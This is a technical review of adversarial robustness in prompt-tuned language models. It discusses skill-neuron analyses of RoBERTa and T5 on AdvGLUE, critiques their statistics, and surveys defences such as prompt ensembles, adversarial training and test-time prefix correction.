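In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of those differences for two of the three architectures. Their Ettin suite contains pairs of encoder-only and decoder-only models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair are the same size and were trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in attention and training objective. The encoder attends to the text in both directions and learns to fill in masked tokens, while the decoder attends only to earlier tokens and learns to predict the next one.

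On clean data, the encoders did better at classification and the decoders at generating text. The difference persisted when Weller and colleagues trained the models on another 50 billion tokens with the opposite objective. On MNLI, a 400-million-parameter encoder still beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder that had received this extra training. Architecture and objective can greatly affect accuracy on clean data, so they could plausibly affect robustness too.

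The suite has no encoder-decoder models, so it can't settle the question about T5 and RoBERTa. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) compares encoder-decoder models with decoder-only ones. It would be unsafe to combine the two studies to rank encoder-only against encoder-decoder models, because that would assume their decoder-only models are interchangeable.

Ettin is still a good starting point, because its training data, data order and more than 200 checkpoints are public. Somebody could pretrain an encoder-decoder model on the same text and add it to the suite. The text includes Flan, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions that covers several GLUE tasks, so the models have probably seen some labelled examples. That would matter less than it does when comparing T5 with RoBERTa, since all the models would have seen the same examples.

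### An experiment that could decide

The experiment needs matched models and two sets of adversarial examples, one made against encoder-only surrogates and one against encoder-decoder surrogates. Both sets should use the same source texts, attacks, number of surrogates and annotator checks. Each model is then prompt-tuned with several seeds and tested on both sets.

Let E₁ and D₁ be the accuracies of the encoder-only and encoder-decoder models on the examples made against encoder-only surrogates, and E₂ and D₂ their accuracies on the other set. Then

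architecture effect = ½[(D₁ + D₂) − (E₁ + E₂)],

closeness effect = ½[(D₁ − E₁) + (E₂ − D₂)].

The accuracies below are invented to show two extreme outcomes.

| Outcome | E₁ | D₁ | E₂ | D₂ | Architecture effect | Closeness effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only closeness matters | 45 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 0 | 15 |
| Only architecture matters | 45 | 60 | 45 | 60 | 15 | 0 |

The encoder-decoder model leads by 15 points on the first set in both cases. AdvGLUE provides only that set, so more testing on it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% probability would require about 784 independent items in each set, or fewer if the models tend to get the same items wrong.

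An encoder-decoder model can't match an encoder-only model in both parameters and computation. T5-base has nearly twice as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, but each input token passes through only the 12 encoder layers. So the experiment should include two encoder-only models, one with the same number of parameters as the encoder-decoder model and one with the same depth and width as its encoder. If the encoder-decoder model beats only the smaller one, size is a more likely explanation than architecture. Adding a decoder-only model, with a third set of adversarial examples made against its own model family, would extend the comparison to the architecture that most current language models use.

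A version that compared existing models, RoBERTa-base and T5.1.1, would need much less compute. It couldn't separate the effect of architecture from those of size and pretraining, but it could still test whether adversarial examples do more harm to models closer to the one they were made against. If RoBERTa overtook T5 on examples made against T5, the lead that Ackermann and Ohmer found would not be evidence that encoder-decoder models are more robust.

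## Checking whether task-specific neurons survive the attack

T5's lead over RoBERTa on AdvQQP and AdvQNLI has several possible explanations, and accuracy scores can't show what happens inside either model. Ackermann and Ohmer therefore examined individual neurons. After prompt tuning, the activations of some neurons predict the right label well, and Ackermann and Ohmer tested whether the same neurons still do so on adversarial text. These neurons appeared to remain predictive in T5 but not in RoBERTa, which could be connected with T5's better scores. But small test sets and a general difference between the two models' activations could produce much of the same pattern.

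### How to find a skill neuron

Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position of the input separately. RoBERTa-base has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total, and T5-base's encoder has the same number. For an input vector v, a neuron with weights k and bias c has the activation a = f(v · k + c), where f is a fixed nonlinear function.

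*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen et al., 2022) measured these activations at the positions of the soft prompt. Attention carries information from the text to those positions, so the neurons there can respond to the text. For a task with labels 0 and 1, the method has four steps.

1. For each neuron N and prompt vector p, average the activation over the n training texts: ā(N, p) = (1/n) Σ a(N, p, x).
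2. For each held-out text x, predict label 1 if a(N, p, x) > ā(N, p) and label 0 otherwise. Acc(N, p) is the share of these predictions that are right.
3. Treat a neuron that is reliably wrong as equally informative, since reversing its predictions would make them right: Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p)).
4. Take the best vector in each prompt, and average over five prompts P₁ to P₅ tuned with different seeds: Pred(N) = (1/5) Σⱼ max Pred(N, p), where the maximum is over the vectors p in Pⱼ.

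The result is the neuron's predictivity. The neurons with the highest predictivity are the skill neurons for the task, though there is no fixed cut-off.

The following invented example shows one neuron on one prompt vector, where its average activation over the training texts is 0.50.

| Held-out text | Label | Activation | Prediction | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | No |
| B | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
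| C | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | No |
| E | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | No |
| F | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | No |

Its accuracy is 1/6, or 17%, so its predictivity on this vector is 83%. If no other vector in the prompt gives a higher score, the neuron scores 83% for that prompt. If its best scores on the other four prompts are 67%, 83%, 100% and 67%, its overall predictivity is 80%.

### Skill neurons on clean data

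Wang, Wen and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa-base with prompts of 127 vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of their seven tasks. In the last column, both the prompt and the model's weights are random.

| Task | Whole model, tuned prompt | Best neuron, tuned prompt | Best neuron, random prompt | Best neuron, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
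| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |

A single neuron predicts the label as well as the whole prompt-tuned model. Neurons also predict it fairly well with a random prompt but barely beat guessing in an untrained model, so they probably acquire most of this ability in pretraining.

Further tests showed that the model uses these neurons. Adding random noise to their activations reduced accuracy much more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons. This was also true of models adapted with BitFit, although the neurons were found using soft prompts. In the top nine layers, Wang, Wen and colleagues also kept only the top 2% of neurons active and fixed the rest at their average activations. Prompt tuning this reduced model still gave 89.3% accuracy on SST-2 and 81.0% on QNLI.

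Ackermann and Ohmer again found skill neurons in RoBERTa and found them in T5 for the first time. On clean data, the most predictive neurons in RoBERTa were about as accurate as the model itself, while those in T5 were sometimes slightly less accurate than the model. Within each model, neuron rankings were similar for tasks of the same type, such as two sentiment datasets, but not for tasks of different types.

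The analysis covers only T5's encoder, because the decoder has no positions for the soft prompt. This makes the two models hard to compare. RoBERTa's top layers are one step from the answer, while T5 has 12 decoder layers between the studied neurons and its answer.

### Rankings and silencing on adversarial data

For each adversarial set, Ackermann and Ohmer kept the average activations from the clean training data and recalculated the neurons' predictivities on the adversarial items. They then calculated the rank correlation between these predictivities and those on the clean counterpart in each layer, and averaged the correlations across layers. The averages were between 0.57 and 0.84 in T5, so neurons that are highly predictive on clean data tend to remain so on adversarial data. In RoBERTa, they were between −0.01 and 0.07, which means the two rankings are practically unrelated.

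They also silenced neurons by setting their activations to zero. Wang, Wen and colleagues had added noise instead, but T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so the same amount of noise would have disturbed the two models differently. Ackermann and Ohmer silenced between 1% and 15% of the neurons, starting with the most predictive, and compared the result with silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

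On clean data, silencing skill neurons lowered accuracy more than silencing random ones in both models. On the adversarial datasets AdvQQP and AdvQNLI, silencing the skill neurons found on clean data still lowered T5's accuracy more than silencing random neurons. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy no more than silencing random neurons did, and sometimes less. The models differed in the same way when skill neurons were found on adversarial data and accuracy was measured on clean data.

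From these results, Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that adversarial attacks may work by changing the activations of skill neurons. The attackers developed the AdvGLUE examples on BERT and RoBERTa, so the examples might disturb RoBERTa's skill neurons while leaving many of T5's intact.

T5's result on AdvSST-2 does not fit this hypothesis well. T5 does no better than RoBERTa there, yet its neuron rankings on SST-2 and AdvSST-2 still correlate at 0.57 or higher. Stable skill neurons are therefore not enough for robustness, at least as this method measures them. The hypothesis could still hold if T5's encoder represents the sentiment correctly and the decoder makes the mistake, but testing that would require a method that works on the decoder.

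### How well a useless neuron can score

On the adversarial sets, almost every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that the model may not rely on some highly predictive neurons, or that these neurons don't encode the right skill. For four of the six scores, a simpler explanation is that step 3 keeps predictivity from falling below 50%, so it is always higher than an accuracy of 37% or 45%.

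The other two scores are T5's 59.2% on AdvQQP and 60.1% on AdvQNLI. A neuron can match these by luck, because the method takes the best of 100 prompt vectors on a very small test set. Suppose a neuron's activations are unrelated to the labels, so its predictions on the 78 AdvQQP items are coin flips. For one vector, its accuracy averages 50% with a standard error of 5.7 points. The best of 100 independent vectors, counting deviations in either direction, averages about 2.7 standard errors from 50%, or a predictivity of about 65%.

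Averaging over five prompts doesn't remove this bias, because each of the five scores is already a maximum. It only makes the scores vary less between neurons, so nearly all useless neurons would score close to 65%.

This figure is a rough upper limit for a typical useless neuron, because the vectors of one prompt all receive information from the same text and their activations are surely correlated. The table shows the expected predictivity, in per cent, if the 100 vectors are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, or to only one.

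| Number of independent vectors | AdvQQP (78 items) | AdvSST-2 or AdvQNLI (148 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| 10 | 60.6 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

With just 10 independent vectors, a useless neuron would score higher than T5 on AdvQQP and could match it on AdvQNLI. The top-ranked of thousands of such neurons would score even higher by chance. Neurons that are more accurate than the model on these sets are therefore not evidence that it has knowledge it fails to use.

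Ackermann and Ohmer point out that the neurons also beat the model on plain accuracy, without step 3, and conclude that reversed predictions don't explain the neurons' advantage. This is correct, but the advantage could still be luck. Even without step 3, the best of 100 independent vectors would score about 64% on AdvQQP by chance. Nearly all of the bias comes from taking the maximum over prompt vectors.

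Wang, Wen and colleagues evaluated neurons for SST-2 on a clean validation set of 13,470 texts. On a set that large, the best of 100 vectors unrelated to the label would score only about 51%, so a neuron with 92% accuracy has a real relationship to it.

A better procedure would choose the prompt vector and the direction of prediction on clean data, fix both, and then measure accuracy on the adversarial items. A useless neuron would then average 50%. This would also reveal neurons whose relationship to the label has reversed. Under the current procedure, a neuron with 90% accuracy on clean data and 20% on adversarial data gets a predictivity of 80% on the adversarial data, so it seems to have survived the attack even though it usually predicts the wrong label.

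Such reversals are plausible if a skill neuron tracks a misleading cue instead of the skill. On their poster, Ackermann and Ohmer acknowledge that some of their skill neurons may reflect spurious correlations. Later work by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, makes this more likely. They extended the method to Qwen 1.5, a decoder-only model with 1.8 billion parameters. They put 20 prompt vectors after the text and looked for neurons whose activations correlate with any chosen quantity, not just the label.

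On HANS, the test set for the word-overlap cue, they found neurons whose activations depend on which misleading rule an item exploits. On multiple-choice arithmetic questions, they looked for neurons that track the model's error. The ten questions on which one such neuron had its lowest activations were all multiplications whose answer can be picked out from the last digit alone. If a neuron tracks a shortcut like this and the shortcut usually gives the right answer on clean data, the neuron will look like a skill neuron.

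### Inactive neurons in T5

Chance alone can't explain why the rankings agree in T5 but not in RoBERTa, because both models had the same test items. A more likely contributor, which Ackermann and Ohmer raise as a possibility, is that most of T5's neurons are inactive at any given moment. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that, on average, only about 3% of T5-base's feed-forward activations are above zero.

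If a neuron is inactive on every prompt vector for both the clean and the adversarial texts, the method always predicts label 0. The neuron's predictivity is then about 50% on a balanced dataset, which puts it at the bottom of both rankings. These shared low ranks alone create a positive correlation, even if the active neurons are ordered completely differently on the two datasets.

To see how large the effect could be, let a share s of the neurons be inactive on both datasets and tie for last place, and let the rest be in unrelated orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the inactive neurons have an average rank of s/2 and the active ones (1 + s)/2. The covariance of the two rankings is s(1 − s)/4 and the variance of each is (1 − s³)/12, so

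rank correlation = 3s / (1 + s + s²).

This is 0.57 when s = 0.25 and 0.84 when s = 0.48. If between a quarter and a half of T5's encoder neurons were inactive on the prompt vectors, they would produce its whole range of correlations even if no skill neurons survived the attack. The calculation applies less well to QQP, where always predicting one label scores well above 50%.

Nobody has reported what share of neurons stay inactive across five prompts and the texts of one task. Li, You and colleagues ran T5 on varied web text and found no permanently inactive neurons in its first encoder layer, although 93.5% of the neurons there were active less than 10% of the time. The prompts and texts of a single task cover a much narrower range of inputs, so many more neurons could be inactive throughout.

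Ackermann and Ohmer tried to correct for T5's generally higher correlations by converting correlations to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each one is from the model's average. T5's clean and adversarial rankings still agreed unusually well, and RoBERTa's still didn't. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that inactive neurons raise all of T5's correlations equally.

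The check does not rule out another version of the problem. The clean and adversarial versions of a task share soft prompts, but different clean tasks do not. If the prompt vectors largely determine which neurons are inactive, the inactive neurons will overlap most between the two versions of one task, which would raise the correlations in question. Recalculating the correlations with only the neurons that are active on both datasets would settle this. Comparing just the top 1% of neurons would also help, because a correlation over all neurons depends mostly on how the neurons irrelevant to the task are ranked.

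Sparse activation could also directly cause robustness. Li, You and colleagues modified an image model so that only the 128 largest activations in each feed-forward layer stayed above zero. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 74.8%, and accuracy on images with three kinds of random noise rose by two to three points. Random noise is much milder than a targeted attack, and Ackermann and Ohmer leave open whether sparsity is connected to adversarial robustness. But if sparsity contributes to T5's robustness and also raises its correlations, robustness and high correlations would occur together even if stable skill neurons did nothing to protect the model.

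### Limits of the silencing tests

Silencing measures the model's dependence on a neuron, but it doesn't avoid the problems with correlations, because RoBERTa had almost no ability left to lose on the adversarial sets. If silencing removed what ability remained on AdvQNLI, accuracy should rise from 45% towards 50%, which would look like an improvement. Ackermann and Ohmer excluded scores below chance from one of their silencing analyses for this reason and showed RoBERTa only for comparison. The contrast between the models in the other tests has the same weakness.

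T5's result on AdvQQP is also ambiguous, because T5 is only as accurate there as a model that always answers "not equivalent". Silencing neurons could lower its accuracy by up to 18 points just by shifting its answers to "equivalent". AdvQNLI is the only set where T5 clearly beat both baselines, so only the silencing result there is straightforward to interpret.

Random neurons are a poor control in T5's encoder. Silencing a random 15% of the encoder's neurons sets 5,530 of them to zero, but with 3% of neurons active, only about 170 of those would have been active at any one position. A neuron that separates two equally common labels has to be above its average on roughly half of the texts, so in T5 it is active on at least that many. Silencing the top skill neurons therefore changes far more activations than silencing random ones, regardless of what the neurons do. Ackermann and Ohmer mention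 that T5's sparsity explains why random silencing hardly affects it, but they don't adjust the control.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which looks for neurons behind judgements of cognitive impairment in audio-language models, uses a better control. For the neuron sets with the largest effects, it draws 20 comparison sets with the same number of neurons in each layer, a similar probability of being active and a similar average activation. Suppressing T5's skill neurons would have to hurt performance more than suppressing sets like these to show that the harm comes from the neurons' role in the task and not just from how active they are.

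One drawback of setting a neuron to zero is that the neuron may never take that value in normal use. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports that in a small Qwen3 model that answers questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones had no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so the model depended on them but got no information from them about the particular question.

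Silencing T5's skill neurons lowers its accuracy, but this doesn't show that they still distinguish the labels under attack. By definition, skill neurons vary with the label on clean data. On adversarial data they could become nearly constant, and silencing them could still hurt the model. A more specific test would replace each neuron's activation with its value on another adversarial item with the opposite label. If accuracy doesn't change, the neurons probably no longer carry usable information about the label.

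### Cause or symptom

Even with better controls, a link between failing skill neurons and wrong answers would not show that the neurons cause the errors. An attack could change the answer by disturbing these neurons. It could also disrupt an earlier step, for example by altering a word so that it splits into unfamiliar pieces, which would then affect both the neurons and the answer.

Skill neurons tend to be in the upper layers, so some of them may only reflect an answer that lower layers have largely determined. If a neuron matches the model's answer 95% of the time, regardless of the correct label, its accuracy is 0.95m + 0.05(1 − m), where m is the model's accuracy.

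| | Clean QNLI | AdvQNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 45.6 |
| T5 | 88.2 | 59.1 |

On clean data, the neuron looks like an excellent skill neuron in both models. On AdvQNLI, its predictivity in RoBERTa on this vector would be only 54.4%, and many useless neurons would score higher by chance. Its rank would fall less in T5. RoBERTa's low correlation could therefore result from the model's wrong answers.

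Studies of near-chance models have a related problem. When a model answers correctly by luck, a search for task-specific neurons selects ones that had nothing to do with the task. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. They therefore ask each question in three versions, each with the options in a different order, and look for neurons that contribute consistently. For AdvGLUE, a similar precaution would require a neuron to predict the right label for both the original text and its altered version.

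*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how attacks affect neurons. The researchers asked language models to name words from their definitions, with and without random characters added to important words. They looked for neurons that were more active on the misspelt definitions than on the correct ones, and they regard these as a kind of skill neuron. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2, a decoder-only model, after they silenced 0.5% of its neurons.

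| Gemma 2 version | Neurons silenced | Correct definitions | Misspelt definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | None | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | Random | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| | Typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 27 billion parameters | None | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| | Random | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| | Typo neurons | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The neurons that respond most to typos are important for misspelt text, but in the smaller model they are at least as important for correctly spelt text. They seem to be part of its ordinary processing of words rather than a separate defence against errors. An attack that changes a few letters can therefore affect neurons that the model needs for the task, as Ackermann and Ohmer's hypothesis requires. But this evidence comes from random typos in another kind of model, and the neurons' extra activity may help to repair the text as well as reflect the damage.

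The most direct test of the hypothesis is to restore the activations. This involves recording the skill neurons' activations at the 100 prompt positions while the model processes an original GLUE text, then setting those neurons to the recorded values while it processes the altered text. Soft prompts are unusually convenient for this experiment because the prompt positions line up in the two runs even if the attack has split a word into more tokens. If disturbed skill neurons cause the errors, restoring them should correct many of the answers, and restoring equally active neurons that are not skill neurons should correct few. Copying the skill neurons' altered activations into a run on the original text should cause errors.

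The experiment should restore neurons one layer at a time, because restoring neurons that only carry the finished answer would also correct the output. It also needs a control with activations from unrelated texts. Yavuz copied neuron activations between questions in three small language models and could usually switch the answer to a chosen alternative, but copying from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably. If skill neurons encode the label, activations from another clean text with the same label should help about as much as those from the original text, and activations from a text with the opposite label should do harm.

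## Making tuned prompts more robust

The simplest way to make a tuned prompt more robust is to tune it on a larger model. In Liu and colleagues' AdvGLUE results, switching from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large raised the average score with prefix tuning by 11 points. The larger model has almost three times as many parameters, so it needs roughly three times as much computation to process each text. Every prompt also has to be tuned again, because the two models have different widths.

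That gain may not hold when the larger model itself is attacked. Wang and Lin also attacked BGE-M3, a fully fine-tuned encoder with 567 million parameters. On SST-2, its accuracy under TextFooler was 6.6%, compared with 7.8% for RoBERTa-base, which is less than a quarter of its size. Under TextBugger, BGE-M3 did better, at 38.0% compared with 31.5%. The two models also differ in pretraining, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it does show that a larger model isn't always more robust.

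### A vote among several prompts

Another remedy is to tune several prompts for one task and take the majority answer. The prompts share one frozen model, so five prompts for RoBERTa-base add only 384,000 parameters, or 0.3% of the model's size. The model must process each text five times, but it can do so in a single batch.

Taking a majority vote among several tuned prompts helps slightly on clean data. In the original prompt tuning experiments, five prompts for T5-XXL averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE, the best of them scored 91.0, and their majority vote scored 91.3.

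On adversarial data a vote could make things worse. If each of five prompts is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Accuracy of each prompt | 37% | 45% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote | 27% | 41% | 68% | 99% |

Prompts tuned for the same frozen model fail on many of the same texts, so a majority vote among them should change accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. Voting helps on items that most prompts get right and hurts on items that most get wrong, and RoBERTa's prompts may get most AdvGLUE items wrong. Ackermann and Ohmer didn't report a majority vote, but anyone with their prompts could test one without further training.

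An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes. In Nookala and colleagues' study, combining models fine-tuned with different written templates gave an AdvGLUE average six points higher than fine-tuning with one template and worked examples. But those models can differ in all their weights, while soft prompts differ only in the vectors placed before the input text.

### Adversarial training of a few parameters

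Adversarial training tunes the prompt on altered inputs that the current model finds especially hard. Ordinary tuning minimises the average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training instead minimises the worst loss within a small region around each text:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ; θ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the trainable parameters, which in prompt tuning are only the soft prompt. Because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts, x stands for the embeddings of the text, δ for a change to them, and ε for the maximum size of that change.

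Finding the exact worst δ takes too much computation, so most methods approximate it with the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embeddings. For a small δ, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ. If each entry can move by at most ε, this approximation is largest when δ = ε sign(g), which moves every entry in the direction that raises the loss.

A toy classifier takes a text embedding of two numbers, x = (0.5, 0.4). Its score for the correct label is z = 2x₁ − x₂ + p, where p represents the soft prompt and starts at 0. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−z)).

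1. Compute the clean loss. The score is 0.6 and the loss is 0.438.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the embedding, which is (−0.709, 0.354).
3. With ε = 0.1, the change is δ = (−0.1, 0.1), so the altered embedding is (0.4, 0.5).
4. Compute the loss again. The score has fallen to 0.3 and the loss has risen to 0.554.
5. Update p to reduce this higher loss. The gradient with respect to p is −0.426, so a step size of 0.5 moves p to 0.213.

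After the update, the loss is 0.469 on the altered embedding and 0.367 on the original. A real soft prompt affects the answer through the whole network, but the procedure is the same.

Random noise is a much weaker substitute, because most of its effects on the loss cancel out. A text of 20 tokens in a model of width 768 has 15,360 embedding entries. If the gradient were equally large for every entry, changes with random signs would typically shift the loss by only 1/124 as much as changes that follow the gradient.

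The alterations also have to fit the prompt. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024), which studies image models, argues for generating them with the current prompt in place, since an attack on the model alone may miss weaknesses of the model and prompt together. ADAPT adds the adversarial loss to the ordinary one, with a weight λ that balances the two. *PTP* (2023) describes adversarial perturbation for soft prompts on language models, but aims to improve ordinary performance rather than adversarial robustness.

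### SDBN on small training sets

In a June 2026 paper, Cohen and colleagues applied the one-step procedure to parameter-efficient methods under the name SDBN ("Small Data, Big Noise"). They tested adapters (small trainable modules inside the frozen model), BitFit, LoRA and a memory-saving version of LoRA, but not soft prompts.

The table shows how many points SDBN added to the accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, an encoder-only model, on a small subset of Banking77. This dataset contains bank customers' questions, which the model sorts by purpose.

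| Method | Clean | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapter | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

The gains are large for the parameter-efficient methods, but in every row the gain is largest on clean text, so the drop from clean to noisy text grew. SDBN seems to have helped these models mainly by teaching them the task better, and less by making them resistant to noise.

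The effect of training-set size supports this interpretation. Cohen and colleagues also trained BERT-base with LoRA on different fractions of Banking77 and the IMDB film reviews, and tested it on clean text.

| Share of training data | Banking77, LoRA alone | Gain from SDBN | IMDB, LoRA alone | Gain from SDBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.6 | +0.2 | 88.3 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 89.1 | +0.9 | 87.5 | +0.5 |
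| 20% | 82.5 | +2.3 | 86.2 | +0.4 |
| 10% | 66.4 | +6.4 | 85.5 | +0.5 |
| 5% | 36.3 | +7.0 | 84.6 | +0.6 |

SDBN helps most where LoRA alone has learned the task badly. On IMDB, LoRA does well even with 5% of the data, and the gain from SDBN stays near half a point. Prompts tuned on all of SST-2, QQP or QNLI already score around 90% or better on clean data, so SDBN would probably add little.

The result also depends heavily on ε. With 1,000 Banking77 texts, SDBN scored 72.9% at ε = 0.0001 and 67.4% at a value ten times smaller. At a value ten times larger it scored 63.0%, which is worse than LoRA alone. The 6.4-point gain in the table is based on the 72.9% score, so Cohen and colleagues seem to have chosen ε and measured the gain on the same data, which would make the gain look too large.

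Small changes to embeddings don't represent typos well. Deleting one letter from "reactivate" splits a single token into three, whose embeddings are far from the original. On BLESS, a dataset of word pairs, SDBN raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points under three kinds of character noise. A variant called SDBN-h generates every possible single-character edit of one kind, such as a deletion, and uses the gradient to choose a damaging one. It raised accuracy from 60.7% to 65.1% on deleted characters, from 56.8% to 62.8% on swapped ones and from 68.5% to 72.5% on doubled ones. But its training included all three kinds of edit, so these scores don't show whether it resists unfamiliar typos.

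A third variant, SDBN-p, is for tasks where the model writes an answer. It takes several LLM-written versions of a text and trains on the one with the highest loss. With 200 training questions from SQuAD, it raised the share of exactly correct answers by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 47.3% to 52.2% when similar-sounding words replaced the originals, a larger gain than on clean text, where the share rose from 58.9% to 59.8%.

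The basic method increased the time per LoRA training step from 116 to 163 milliseconds and barely changed memory use. The test noise was random, not chosen to fool the model, so none of these results measures robustness to an attack.

### Adversarial training against real attacks

Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, provide evidence closer to prompt tuning. They trained ten-position prefixes for GPT2-medium, a decoder-only model with 345 million parameters. Their adversarial training used ten gradient steps per update instead of one. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 under five attacks. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, VIPER uses look-alike characters, SCPN paraphrases the sentence, and UAT puts the same few trigger words in front of every text.

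| Training | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | UAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 92.5 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 31.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Adversarial prefix tuning | 93.6 | 30.6 | 7.3 | 35.4 | 25.0 | 4.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7 | 24.8 | 4.6 | 30.2 | 17.7 | 23.9 |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | 93.6 | 48.4 | 33.4 | 48.3 | 44.6 | 14.2 |

In Yang and Liu's experiment, adversarial training added about 10 points to prefix tuning and 24 to full fine-tuning across the four attacks that alter the sentence itself. Cohen and colleagues instead found larger gains for parameter-efficient methods. The two results are compatible because Cohen and colleagues measured how much a regulariser helps when data are scarce, while Yang and Liu measured resistance to attacks. Yang and Liu's experiment is more relevant to a prompt that already does well on clean data.

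Adversarial prefix tuning was also slower, taking 17.7 GPU minutes per pass through the SST-2 training data instead of 3.7. When Yang and Liu trained it for only as long as standard prefix tuning needed, its clean accuracy was about two points lower. They also tried penalising differences between the model's predictions on original and altered text, but clean accuracy stayed at zero for at least the first 15 passes. This suggests that a small set of parameters can be hard to train this way.

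The benefit of adversarial training varies greatly between studies. Wang and Lin applied three embedding-based versions to a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and attacked each resulting model with TextFooler. Accuracy on SST-2 was between 6.4% and 9.2%, compared with 7.8% without a defence. Training took 2.6 to 6.3 times as long.

### Correcting the prefix at test time

To defend against attacks, Yang and Liu adjust the prefix at test time, without changing the training procedure. They assume that an attack shifts the model's activations away from those that normally accompany correct answers.

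1. Run the training texts through the model with the tuned prefix. For each text that the model classifies correctly, record the activations at the position where it predicts the label.
2. In each layer j, use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these activations vary. This gives a matrix Qⱼ that keeps the part of an activation along those directions and removes the rest.
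3. For each batch of test texts, add a second prefix to the first and tune it for five or ten steps to minimise Σⱼ ‖Hⱼ(I − Qⱼ)‖, where Hⱼ contains the batch's activations in layer j. The sum covers the bottom three layers.
4. Classify the texts with the two prefixes added together.

Step 3 needs no labels, and the model's weights stay frozen throughout. The table shows accuracy before and after the correction. AG's News is a news topic dataset with four labels, and SNLI is an entailment dataset with three.

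| Dataset (chance level) | Correction | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | UAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | No | 92.5 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 31.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| | Yes | 92.6 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 58.5 | 46.7 | 85.7 |
| AG's News (25%) | No | 86.4 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 52.2 |
| | Yes | 86.5 | 53.9 | 24.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 76.5 |
| SNLI (33%) | No | 72.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 30.2 |
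| | Yes | 72.7 | 34.7 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 36.6 | 71.0 |

The correction works well against trigger words on all three datasets and does not reduce accuracy on clean text. Its results against the other attacks are weaker. On SST-2, it raises accuracy under VIPER by 43 points, but only to 44.7%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Of the four attacks that alter the sentence, only the paraphrase attack has a corrected accuracy clearly above chance. The correction may counteract the attack without recovering the sentence's meaning. On AG's News, most corrected scores are well above chance, but so were the uncorrected scores, and the gains are at most 11 points.

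The extra tuning increased the time to classify the SST-2 test set from 0.3 to 1.0 GPU minutes. Preparing the matrices took one minute for SST-2 and 12 hours for the much larger SNLI. When texts are processed in a batch, the answer for each text also depends on the other texts. When Yang and Liu processed texts one at a time, accuracy under UAT on SST-2 fell from 85.7% to 73.1%, while the other scores hardly changed.

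In a more realistic test, Yang and Liu mixed clean texts with texts altered by TextBugger and processed them one at a time. The correction raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained prefix from 60.7% to 69.7%. They expect the method to work for soft prompts too, but tested it only on prefixes, which can adjust every layer directly.

### Robust search for word prompts

A prompt made of ordinary words has no gradient, but a search can still aim for good worst-case performance. Li's DRO-InstructZero looks for an instruction v that solves

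max over v of min over Q of E[score of v on examples from Q],

where Q ranges over distributions close to the one used in the search. Adversarial training protects against small changes to each text, while this objective protects against changes in how often different kinds of example occur.

Vicuna, an open language model, writes candidate instructions, and ChatGPT tests them on 20 validation examples per task. The search works on two tasks at a time and gives more weight, within limits, to the one with the lower predicted score. It then picks the candidates that do best under those weights.

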